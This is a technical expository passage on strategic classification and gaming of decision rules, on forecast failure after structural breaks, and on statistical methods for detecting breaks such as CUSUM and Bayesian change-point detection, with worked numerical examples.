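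If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Their theorem covers the worst case, and retraining can still settle when its conditions don't hold. They simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people, who could manipulate three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivities and failed to settle at high ones. Only the lowest sensitivity they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

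Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model can be the worst one available, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves. For example, suppose the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, and people respond to the model by setting z = 0.75θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards zero, where the loss is 0. But after people respond, the loss of any model is −0.25θ², so every other model does better. The designer would not see this in the data, because people set z = 0 when θ = 0, and on that data θ = 0 has the lowest loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice designers stop retraining once the updates become small enough. Small updates are a sign of stability, but they do not show that the loss is low.

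### A worked example

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a model simple enough to solve by hand. Let y be a person's natural behaviour, with variance 1. The designer wants to predict y but observes x = y + b/c, where b is the weight that the rule puts on x. The quantity 1/c varies between people, independently of y, with variance v. After fitting an intercept to remove the average effect of gaming, the designer has an expected squared error of

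$$L(b) = (1-b)^2 + v\,b^4$$

The first term is the cost of giving too little weight to natural behaviour. The second is the noise from gaming, which grows quickly with b because a heavier weight both encourages gaming and passes more of it into the prediction. A regression of y on the gamed data gives the next weight:

$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + v\,b^2}$$

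| Rule | Weight, v = 1 | Loss, v = 1 | Weight, v = 10 | Loss, v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore x | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive (trained before any gaming) | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 10.00 |
| Stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Anticipates gaming | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The naive rule fits the training data perfectly, but when v = 1, gaming makes it no better than ignoring x. Retraining then moves the weight to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually to 0.68. The weight of 0.61 is almost ideal, but the designer moves away from it after retraining on the next round of data.

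The best rule uses less of the information than the data seem to justify. Lowering b slightly from the stable weight barely affects how well the rule fits the existing data, but it noticeably reduces gaming. The designer has to commit to the lower weight, because once people have adapted to a weight of 0.59, a regression on their data gives 0.74, and adopting that weight brings the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik add that competition can rule out such restraint, since a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage against rivals that use it fully.

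In this example, retraining provides most of the benefit, cutting the loss from 1.00 to 0.32. Anticipating the response saves only another 0.03. But the benefit of retraining depends on the weight settling. Near the stable weight, each round multiplies the remaining error by −2(1 − b), so the process settles only if the stable weight is above one half, which requires v < 4. When v is above 4, the weight cycles. At v = 10, it alternates between about 0.89 and 0.11, and the loss alternates between about 6.2 and 0.8, so on average the designer would do much better by ignoring x. Moving only halfway to the new estimate each time would end the cycle here, though the weight would settle at 0.39 rather than the best value, 0.32.

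### Opponents and worst-case rules

In the worked example, applicants want high scores, and any harm to the designer is a side effect. At the other extreme is a zero-sum game, where the opponent gains exactly what the designer loses. The designer's safest choice is then a worst-case rule, which minimises the greatest loss that the opponent can cause. If the opponent can change the features by any δ of length up to r, the designer of a linear rule with weights w solves

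$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell\big(w \cdot (x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The opponent can shift a score by at most r‖w‖, so the rule has to classify correctly with that much to spare.

This protection lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, as it did for the image classifier described earlier. Suppose a filter gives each message a suspicion score. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around a mean of 0 for ordinary mail and 3 for spam. Half of all messages are spam, and spammers can lower their scores by up to 1 point. The table gives the error rates for the cutoff that is best when spammers don't disguise their messages and for the worst-case cutoff.

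| Cutoff | Spammers do not disguise messages | All spammers disguise messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 1.0 (worst-case) | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The lower cutoff makes fewer errors overall if spammers disguise more than about 45% of spam. But it blocks 16% of ordinary mail, compared with 7% for the higher cutoff, and a provider may find 16% unacceptable even under attack.

Brückner and Scheffer consider the zero-sum assumption too pessimistic for many real opponents. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, which is not the same as wanting the email provider to make as many mistakes as possible.

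Designers may also be unsure what gaming will cost in future, especially if their own rule affects it. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, while applicants spent more on essay coaching. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) proposes choosing this year's rule to prepare for the worst costs it might lead to next year. In simulations based partly on admissions data, this rule performed worse in the first year than one that ignored its effect on costs, but had a lower total loss over both years, partly because it made later gaming more expensive.

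Randomisation is another defence. Suppose that 90% of fraudulent loan applications contain forged payslips and 10% use stolen identities, and that a lender can check each application for only one of these. Always checking payslips catches 90% of the fraud today, but none once the fraudsters switch to stolen identities. Choosing the check by a coin toss catches half, whichever method the fraudsters use. The lender's detection rate is 40 percentage points lower today, but the lender doesn't have to predict what the fraudsters will do next.

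A rule that randomises near the cutoff can also remove the incentive to game. In the earlier credit-score example, suppose the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero at a score of 45 to 100% at 55. Each extra point then adds ten percentage points to the chance of a loan, which is worth exactly what the point costs, so nobody gains by gaming. If scores are evenly spread, this rule makes a quarter as many mistakes as the gamed cutoff at 50. The cutoff at 60 makes none, but creditworthy applicants who start below 60 have to pay to raise their scores.

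### The speed of retraining

So far, the designer has moved first and everyone else has responded. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on who adapts faster. If a provider retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers gain little by optimising against today's filter. They have to anticipate the retrained filter, so in effect they move first. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides prefer this order for logistic regression when gaming leaves the correct labels unchanged.

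That result treats the people responding as a single player who takes the retrained rule into account. One loan applicant among thousands has no noticeable effect on the next model, but a coordinated group does and can use this to its advantage. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to make the app raise fares, then logged back on to collect them.

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, found that faster retraining can favour gaming. In their model, many lenders and applicants gradually adopt whichever strategies work best. Moderate lenders accept creditworthy applicants but cannot detect fakes. Strict lenders reject fakes, but they also reject creditworthy applicants who do not pay to strengthen their applications. If enough applicants are creditworthy, the market can end up either with all lenders strict,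 so that creditworthy applicants bear the extra cost, or with all lenders moderate, so that the other applicants get accepted by faking.

In one set of simulations, 85% of applicants were creditworthy, and lenders gained 20 on a good loan and lost 50 on a bad one. They therefore earned an average of 17 per applicant in the strict state and 9.5 in the moderate state, where gaming prevails. When lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, 30% of starting conditions led to the moderate state, compared with 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast. Strict lenders lose business until creditworthy applicants learn to meet their standards, and lenders that adapt quickly are more likely to relax those standards before that happens.

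Couto and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Zrnic's because their lenders compete. Their lenders also retrain differently, by moving between two fixed standards, whereas Zrnic's designer refits a model to new data. Neither result supports a general rule that faster retraining is better or worse.

### Secrecy

Concealing the rule can prevent gaming only while the rule stays secret. If applicants don't know that the credit-score cutoff is 50, they can't aim for it, and the naive rule stays accurate. But Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is fragile, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Regulators may also require disclosure. An organised opponent can probe a model, for example by sending test messages through a spam filter.

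Secrecy also makes it harder for the designer to predict how people will respond. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) analyses designers who hide a strategy-robust rule but still assume that people respond as if they knew it. In the credit-score example, the cutoff of 60 works because creditworthy applicants know they have to reach it. If the lender keeps it secret and applicants believe the cutoff is 50, those between 50 and 60 don't try to raise their scores, and the lender wrongly rejects them all. A strategy-robust rule can therefore do worse than a naive one when applicants don't know it.

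Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a designer who conceals the current rule from people who know the earlier ones. People respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the rule can multiply the designer's mistakes by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. In other cases, the factor is proportional to the number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same one. People who know the rule leave their features alone when they cannot get a favorable decision, which reveals their true profile. If they have to guess the rule, they may change their features even when this doesn't help them, which makes it harder for the designer to learn from them.

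These are worst-case results for learning methods that do not randomise, and they assume that some rule would make no mistakes once people responded to it. They are a reason not to hide only the latest version of a rule from people who have seen the earlier ones, but they do not apply to a lender whose rules have never been public.

### Gaming and real improvement

Most of these models assume that changing the features leaves the true outcome unchanged. But some changes, such as paying off a debt, can improve it. Suppose that in the worked example a share k of each person's effort improves y itself. The loss becomes

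$$L(b) = (1-b)^2 + v\,b^2\,(b-k)^2$$

With v = 1, the best weight rises from 0.59 when all the effort is gaming (k = 0) to about 0.78 when half of it is real. If all of it is real, the naive weight of 1 is perfect. A designer who treats all adaptation as gaming therefore gives too little weight to useful information and weakens people's incentive to improve. Frankel and Kartik note that a college may want to reward skill at preparing for tests if that skill helps students in later courses. Their argument for a lower weight can then reverse.

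Whether people improve or cheat also depends on what the designer can detect. When Couto and colleagues let moderate lenders recognise fakes, 96% of starting conditions ended with lenders staying moderate, creditworthy applicants doing nothing extra, and the others improving honestly. Since perfect detection is unrealistic, they also tried having strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify. From most starting conditions, the weaker applicants then improved, but creditworthy ones still had to strengthen their applications. From others, the market cycled as faking spread under moderate lenders, lenders became stricter in response, and applicants went back to honest improvement. This version still assumes that strict lenders catch anyone who uses the explanation to fake a better application.

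## Why forecasts fail after a structural break

Forecasts based on old data may get only slightly worse when borrowers adapt to a lender's model or a central bank changes its rule, but other changes ruin them. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) argue that unexpected location shifts are the main cause of forecast failure, meaning errors significantly worse than the model's past performance suggested. Without such a shift, even a misspecified model rarely fails in this sense.

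One taxonomy divides forecast error into seven sources. The most important distinction is whether a source moves the average error away from zero. A source that does makes forecasts miss repeatedly in the same direction, while the others make forecasts less precise but leave them equally likely to miss in either direction.

| Source of error | Example in forecasting inflation | Effect on the average error |
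|---|---|---|
| Location shift after fitting | Average inflation rises from 2% to 6% | Moves it away from zero |
| Change in a slope | Inflation returns to its average faster than before | None if the average stays the same |
| Wrong average in the fitted model | The forecaster missed an earlier shift | Moves it away from zero |
| Wrong or missing variables | The model uses too few past values | Usually none |
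| Errors in the data | The first estimate of current inflation is too high | Can move it away from zero |
| Estimation error | The sample is short | Usually little, but forecasts are less precise |
| Unpredictable events | The oil price suddenly jumps | Usually none |

### A wrong model without a break

Suppose that an outcome y depends on two unrelated variables, z₁ and z₂, with averages κ₁ and κ₂:

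$$y = \theta + \beta_1(z_1 - \kappa_1) + \beta_2(z_2 - \kappa_2) + \varepsilon$$

A forecaster who doesn't know about z₂ leaves the term β₂(z₂ − κ₂) out of every forecast. The term averages zero, so omitting it causes no bias. The omission makes the errors larger, but by the same amount in the training data as afterwards. If the omitted term and ε each have a variance of 1, the average squared error is 2 in both periods. Including z₂ would make the forecasts more accurate, but the errors are no larger than the forecaster expected from the training data.

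Now let β₂ be 1 and let the average of z₂ rise by 3. Forecasts are then 3 too low on average, and the average squared error rises from 2 to 11. Leaving out z₂ caused no unexpected error until its average changed. Even a model that described the past exactly would not protect the forecaster, because θ could also shift.

### A shift in the average

Consider a series that tends to return to an average, μ:

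$$y_t = \mu + 0.8\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

In each period, the series closes a fifth of its gap from μ, apart from random noise. Suppose that μ has long been 10, that the forecaster knows both 10 and 0.8 exactly, and that μ then rises to 15. The series starts to close a fifth of its gap from 15, while the model still predicts that it will close a fifth of its gap from 10. The two targets are 5 apart, so the forecast for the next period is a fifth of 5, or 1.0, too low on average, and this error never shrinks. Even after the series has settled around 15, the model's predictions average 14.

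The no-change forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one, does just as badly at first. The series rises on average from 10 to 11, then to 11.8 and 12.44, so the forecast is too low by 1.0, then 0.8, then 0.64. The error shrinks by a fifth each period and soon becomes negligible.

The old model does much worse over longer horizons. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, derive the average error for models of this kind. If only the average changes, from μ to μ*, the error h periods ahead is

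$$(1 - 0.8^h)\,(\mu^* - \mu)$$

The model's forecast is too low by 3.4 at five periods, 4.5 at ten and 4.9 at twenty, because it predicts a slow fall from 15 back to 10 that does not happen. A no-change forecast that starts ten periods after the shift is at most about 0.5 too low at any horizon.

Clements and Hendry show that the same thing happens in the larger models economists use for whole economies. These models include long-run relationships, such as the one between spending and income, and predict that the economy will return to them. After a relationship shifts, the models keep predicting a return to the old one.

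A change in the slope harms forecasts much less if the average stays the same. Suppose the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while μ remains 10. The old model's average error is still zero, and its average squared error rises by only 19%. Such a change is hard to notice in the forecasts, which fits Hendry and Santos's finding that break tests mainly detect shifts in averages. A policymaker who relies on the old slope to predict the effect of a decision can still be misled.

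But a slope change can also move the average. Written with an intercept, the same series is y_t = 2 + 0.8y_{t−1} + ε_t, and its average is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. If the intercept stays at 2 when the slope falls to 0.4, the average drops to 3.3. Castle and colleagues call this an induced shift.

### Robust forecasting devices and their costs

The no-change forecast recovers because the latest value already reflects the new average, along with any influence the forecaster left out or didn't know about. It doesn't model causes, so it doesn't help in choosing a policy. It also gives no warning of a shift. Clements and Hendry acknowledge that such methods follow events more than they forecast them.

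An intercept correction keeps the model but adds its latest error to the next forecast. If the model was 1.0 too low last time, the forecaster raises the next forecast by 1.0. In the example, this gives

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = y_t + 0.8\,(y_t - y_{t-1})$$

The formula no longer contains the old average. Differencing the model, which means predicting the change in y from the previous change, gives exactly the same forecast. After one bad forecast, the average error is zero.

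The correction also adds noise. The latest error contains the shift but also that period's random ε, and the correction carries both into the next forecast. When nothing has changed, this doubles the average squared error. After a shift, the correction therefore reduces the average squared error only if the bias it removes is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Here the bias is 1.0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the old model's average squared error after the shift is 5, while the corrected model's is 8.

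A milder remedy is to re-estimate the model on a rolling window of the most recent observations. If the forecaster knows the slope and re-estimates only the intercept, a window of w observations raises the average squared error by a fraction 1/w when nothing has changed, and removes the bias in w equal steps after a shift. An intercept correction is the extreme case, with a window of one observation.

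Nobody knows in advance which window will be best. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes Pesaran and Timmermann's proposal to average the forecasts from many windows, and reports that it works well in practice. The table compares the devices for one-period-ahead forecasts in the example. The forecaster makes the first forecast just before the shift.

| Device | 1st forecast | 2nd | 3rd | 11th | 21st | Extra squared error if nothing changes |
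|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| No change | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 11% |
| Intercept correction or differencing | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Window of 20 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 5% |
| Average of windows of 10, 20 and 40 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 4% |

All five devices fail to predict the shift itself. For a while afterward, the average over windows is more accurate than the single window of 20, but it takes longer to lose the last of its bias because its longest window still contains data from before the shift. In quiet times, the average is slightly more accurate than the single window.

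If nothing has changed, the errors of both methods also grow relative to the old model's as the horizon lengthens. At long horizons, the no-change forecast has twice the old model's average squared error, and the intercept correction has about ten times the old model's if the forecaster carries it forward through every period.

An intercept correction also magnifies errors in the data. If the first estimate of the latest value is 1 too high, the old model's next forecast is 0.8 too high, but the corrected forecast is 1.8 too high. A forecaster should apply the correction only if there has been a shift, but cannot distinguish a shift from a measurement error with a single data point.

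These devices work best when a shift lasts. If μ rises to 15 for one period and then returns to 10, the old model makes one biased forecast, while the corrected model makes two, the first too low and the second too high. An opponent who knows that a forecaster corrects for the latest error could exploit this by changing back as soon as the correction takes effect.

### British output and unemployment

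British data from the Great Recession show when intercept correction and differencing are worthwhile. Economic models fitted to data from 1958 to 2007 gave very different one-quarter-ahead forecasts of GDP growth from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011. Autoregressions, which predict growth from its own past values, and vector autoregressions, which add inflation and interest rates, fitted the earlier data best but made very large errors as output fell. With an intercept correction or differencing, the same models showed no significant forecast failure, although their margins of uncertainty were wider.

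The vector autoregression gave some of the worst forecasts in its ordinary form. After differencing, with the same coefficients, it gave some of the best and had the smallest typical error for quarterly growth. Methods that kept a model's coefficients tended to do better than simple no-change rules. So the old relationships still helped predict how growth moves from quarter to quarter, even though the old average did not.

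Unemployment was easy to forecast over much the same period. Annual models based on data from 1865 to 2008 showed no forecast failure from 2009 to 2014, with or without a robust device. GDP fell by about 6%, yet unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in GDP had raised it from 7% to 10%. The models related unemployment to the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate. Both rates fell in the recession, so their shifts may largely have cancelled out. The robust devices did not help because there was no location shift to correct, and in 2010 they did worse than the plain models. They did better in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when average unemployment shifted.

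These comparisons rest on 14 forecasts of GDP growth and six of unemployment. The GDP forecasts used figures as they stood in July 2011, some of which had been revised, so they do not show how well the devices would have worked with the data forecasters had at the time.

Castle and colleagues fitted two models to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the record fall during the first pandemic lockdown, and used them to forecast from January 2021 to June 2022. The first, a simple autoregression, fitted the data very badly but forecast well. The second added seven terms for sudden jumps and shifts during 2020. It fitted far better, with a typical error of 0.2%, but forecast very badly.

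They argue that an unmodelled shift pushes the estimated slope towards 1, and that with a slope of 1 the autoregression forecasts no change apart from a constant trend. The simple model therefore became robust by accident. The second model treated the jumps as changes in the average, although the slope had probably changed too. They propose letting the slope change at each detected shift, which can markedly improve forecasts after an induced shift. They add that overfitting and bad luck may also explain why the second model failed.

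### Unstable models and unstable forecasts

Forecasters have reason to guard against structural breaks because economic relationships are often unstable. In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) tested for instability in 76 monthly series about the post-war American economy. They found it was widespread both in models that predict a series from its own past and in 5,700 models that pair one series with another. In the version published in 1996, they concluded that a significant fraction of the models were substantially unstable.

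They also compared forecasts from sixteen models, some of which adapted to change, for example by letting the coefficients drift. The adaptive models had only limited success in beating simple autoregressions. This may be because many of the breaks changed slopes more than averages. Such breaks leave little bias to remove, and adapting adds noise. However, the comparison does not establish the reason.

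Rossi makes a more general point: breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasts to get worse. In one of her examples, y = βx + ε, where x and ε average zero, and the forecaster always predicts zero. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2 \sigma_x^2$$

where σ_ε² and σ_x² are the variances of ε and x. If σ_x² is 1, β rises from 1 to 2 and σ_ε² falls from 4 to 1, the expected squared error is 5 both before and after. On the other hand, if x simply becomes more variable, the forecasts get worse although β has not changed. Rossi therefore advises forecasters to test the performance of the forecasts instead of the stability of the coefficients.

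A test of this kind comes from Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*. They define a forecast breakdown as performance on new data that is significantly worse than performance on the data used for fitting. For each forecast they compute a surprise loss, which is the loss on the new observation minus the average loss in the fitting data:

$$SL_{t+1} = L_{t+1} - \bar{L}_t$$

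The loss is usually the squared error. They then average n surprise losses and divide by an estimate of the sampling error:

$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\;\overline{SL}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

If the model performs as expected, the average surprise loss should be close to zero. A value of t above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. In the worked example with a noise variance of 1, the shift raises the old model's average squared error from 1 to 2, so its average surprise loss is 1.

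The forecaster can fit the model once, refit it on a rolling window or refit it on all data so far. Forecasters can use a single fit to compare performance before and after a particular date, and either kind of refitting to test whether regular updates have kept up with change. Because fitting makes past errors look too small, Giacomini and Rossi also propose a correction. It multiplies the average past loss by about 1 + 2k/m for a model with k coefficients and m observations, which is a 20% increase for five coefficients and 50 observations.

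In the simulations, the breakdown test was less likely than a standard break test to detect a single, permanent shift in the average. Its rolling version was the most likely to detect an average that moved back and forth every 50 periods, and only the breakdown test could detect an increase in the noise. When the simulations used a stable relationship between inflation and actual American unemployment figures, the standard test wrongly reported a break every time, because the behaviour of unemployment had changed. The breakdown test correctly found the forecasts reliable.

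The test cannot distinguish a breakdown caused by a shift in the average from one caused by increased noise, so the forecaster cannot tell from the test alone how to respond. A shift in the average requires correcting the forecast itself, whereas increased noise may only require a wider margin of error around the same forecast.

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to Phillips-curve forecasts of American inflation. Using the data available at the time, they found strong evidence of breakdown in forecasts one year ahead but little in those three months ahead. With revised data, they found evidence at one month but not at longer horizons. They also regressed the surprise losses on economic conditions to see whether breakdowns are predictable. Changes in inflation's volatility and in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates helped explain when the forecasts did badly.

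### Breaks that someone might have foreseen

The case for robust devices assumes that the forecaster cannot see the shift coming, but some breaks have visible causes. Others may be non-linear relationships that the model treats as linear. For example, falling house prices may barely affect defaults until borrowers owe more than their homes are worth, and then affect them a great deal. A linear model would seem to have a structural break at that point, even though the underlying process had not changed. Clements and Hendry accept that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as on the world. A model with the right term for the change would have constant coefficients throughout.

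*Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) lists the conditions for forecasting a break. The break must be predictable, and information that predicts it must exist and be available in time. The model must include that information, the forecaster needs a workable way to select the model, and the resulting forecast must be accurate enough to be useful.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 met few of these conditions. Instruments that could have tracked the wave after the earthquake existed in the Pacific but not yet in the Indian Ocean. Before the financial crisis, there were some warning signs, such as risky mortgages and heavy borrowing by banks. But large loans that banks kept off their balance sheets came to light only later, and the decision to let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt may not have been predictable.

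Useful information may also lie outside the data that economists normally use. Britain's Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, which shifted the demand for money relative to prices and incomes. A forecaster would have had to follow legislation to anticipate the shift.

Non-linear models can help when a shift resembles earlier ones, but only if their training data include those earlier shifts. A lender whose records cover only years of rising house prices has no data on borrowers who owe more than their homes are worth. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry add that breaks and non-linear relationships can look alike in a limited sample, so a flexible model may fit an old break as if it were a lasting relationship. They had no clear-cut example of an economic break being forecast.

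Even a correct warning can look like a mistake afterwards, because people may act on it and prevent the break. Adversaries make breaks harder to predict, since a fraud ring planning a new method has a strong incentive to hide the information forecasters would need. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry still think it is worth trying to forecast breaks, but they advise having a robust forecasting device ready for when a forecast fails.

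## Detecting a structural break in time

A forecaster who keeps a robust forecasting device in reserve has to decide when to switch to it. A break is fairly easy to find in hindsight, because a researcher with a complete series can compare the data on either side of any date. A lender watching its defaults has to decide every month whether a break has occurred, using only the data so far, with at most a few observations from the new regime. Statisticians have developed separate methods for finding past breaks and for detecting new ones as data arrive.

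### Testing past data for breaks

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a break at a known date, such as the Federal Reserve's policy change of October 1979. The researcher fits the model once to all the data, then separately to the data before and after that date. Two separate fits nearly always leave smaller errors than one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

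$$F = \frac{(SSR - SSR_1 - SSR_2)/q}{(SSR_1 + SSR_2)/(n - 2q)}$$

SSR is the sum of squared errors from the single fit, SSR₁ and SSR₂ are the sums from the separate fits, q is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. Suppose a model has two coefficients and 100 observations, and splitting the data cuts the sum of squared errors from 120 to 100. F is then 9.6. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.1 only 5% of the time.

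Researchers often don't know when a break might have occurred. Richard Quandt proposed computing the test statistic for every possible date and taking the largest value. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the usual thresholds produce too many false positives. Donald Andrews derived the correct thresholds in 1993. For a single coefficient, the 5% threshold is 3.84 if the researcher knows the date and about 8.7 if the researcher searches the middle 70% of the sample.

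A series may also have several breaks. For one break, two breaks and so on, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's method finds the dates that leave the smallest total error, then tests whether each extra break improves the fit by more than chance would. With 100 observations, there are over 150,000 ways to place three breaks. But they all draw on the same 5,050 possible segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and combine the results.

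These tests need data from both sides of a break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, note that researchers typically exclude the last 5% to 15% of the sample. With 200 months of data and a 15% exclusion, the test cannot find a break in the last 30 months, when a forecaster most needs to detect one.

Repeating the tests raises the chance of a false alarm. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. A lender that reran it every month on a growing dataset would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

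### Monitoring with a fixed chance of a false alarm

In 1975 Brown, Durbin and Evans introduced a test based on a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, of forecast errors. In each period, the researcher forecasts the next value from the earlier data, divides the error by its expected standard deviation, and adds the result to a running total. While the coefficients stay constant, the total wanders around zero. After a location shift, the errors tend to have the same sign and the total drifts away from zero. The test can use the most recent data and doesn't require the researcher to specify the kind of break in advance, but Eklund and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell afterwards what caused the break.

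Chu, Stinchcombe and White adapted this approach to live monitoring in 1996. The forecaster starts with m observations that are free of breaks and keeps adding errors to the total, Q, as new data arrive. The alarm threshold rises over time, so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays fixed. One such threshold, accurate when m is large, is

$$|Q_n| \ge \sqrt{n\,\big[a^2 + \ln(n/m)\big]}$$

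where n is the number of observations so far. Setting a² to 7.78 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over an unlimited period. The threshold starts at 2.8 standard deviations of the total, compared with 1.96 for a single test, and reaches 3.2 when n is ten times m.

The strict limit on false alarms makes late breaks slow to detect. In the simplest model, the forecaster re-estimates an average every period. With m = 100, if the true average shifts by one standard deviation right after the first 100 observations, the total typically takes about 40 periods to reach the threshold. If the same shift comes after 1,000 observations, it takes about 112 periods, because the total by then contains much more noise.

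### False alarms and detection delay

Factories have long used another kind of CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It avoids this slowdown by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$S(t) = \max\big(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - k\big)$$

Here z(t) is the latest reading minus its normal average, in standard deviations. The allowance k is how far a reading can exceed that average without raising the total S, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5, z values of 0.3, 1.6, 0.9 and −0.2 give totals of 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 0.8. A second total, computed with the sign of z reversed, detects falls.

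In normal times, z averages zero, so S tends to lose half a point each period and stays near zero. If the average rises by one standard deviation, S gains half a point each period and reaches a threshold of 4 in about eight periods. The table gives textbook values for the average number of periods until an alarm, with both totals running and k = 0.5.

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | h = 4 | h = 5 |
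|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 168 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 74 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

An approximation by David Siegmund gives nearly the same figures and explains the pattern. Let b = h + 1.166. With k = 0.5, the average time to a false alarm and the average delay after a shift of one standard deviation are roughly

$$e^{b} - b - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2(b - 1)$$

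This gives one false alarm about every 169 periods and a delay of 8.3 periods at h = 4, and one about every 469 periods and a delay of 10.3 at h = 5. Raising h by one makes false alarms almost three times as rare but adds only two periods of delay. At h = 8, a false alarm comes about once in 9,600 periods and the delay is about 16.

A better detector cannot remove this trade-off between false alarms and delay. If the size of the shift is known and k is set to half of it, no other method with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. For a lender with monthly data, h = 4 means a false alarm every 14 years and a delay of eight months, on average. But if the lender monitors 100 groups of borrowers separately, it gets a false alarm in one of them about every seven weeks. The best value of h depends on how much false alarms and late detection each cost the lender.

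The figures also depend on the readings being independent and normally distributed, with a known average and spread. Default rates tend to stay high or low for months at a time, which makes false alarms more frequent than the table shows. A lender can reduce this problem by monitoring the errors of a good forecasting model instead of the default rate.

### Probabilities and bets

Bayesian online change-point detection gives the probability of a break instead of a yes-or-no alarm. Ryan Adams and David MacKay published a widely used version in 2007. The method keeps a list of possible times since the last break, each with a probability. For each new reading, it calculates how likely that reading was under each possibility, using only the data since the supposed break. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, allowing for a small chance that a new regime has just begun.

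For example, suppose the old average is 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and breaks happen in 1% of periods. Averages in new regimes vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. A reading of 3 raises the probability of a break from 1% to 15%, because such a reading is much more likely in a new regime than in the old one. A second reading of 3 raises it to 92%. The method also estimates which data belong to the current regime, so a forecaster can use it to choose training data.

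Whether a method detects a structural break depends on how often it assumes breaks occur and how it models noise. If the real noise produces occasional extreme values, a method that assumes normally distributed noise will wrongly identify some of them as breaks.

Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, need much weaker assumptions. For each new reading, the computer calculates p, the share of all readings so far that are at least as unusual, breaking ties at random. If the order of the data doesn't matter, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The computer then places imaginary bets against this. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it each period by, for instance,

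$$f(p) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A p of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, while a p of 0.64 reduces it by more than a third. The average of f over all values of p is 1, so without a break the bets make no profit on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the readings.

When there is no break, however, this bet typically loses about 18% of the capital each period. After 100 periods almost nothing is left, so making up the loss after a later break takes a long time. A common remedy is to reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below that, much as Page's CUSUM resets at zero. Resetting removes the 1% guarantee, and false alarms recur as they do with the CUSUM. The method also treats any dependence on order as a change, so ordinary seasonal patterns can trigger an alarm.

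### Whether detection improves forecasts

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price tested whether monitoring for breaks improves forecasts. Their forecaster uses all the data until a CUSUM monitor raises an alarm, then assumes the break happened on that date. After a short wait for new data, the forecaster combines two models, one fitted to all the data and one fitted only to data since the alarm. The second model gets steadily more weight until it replaces the first.

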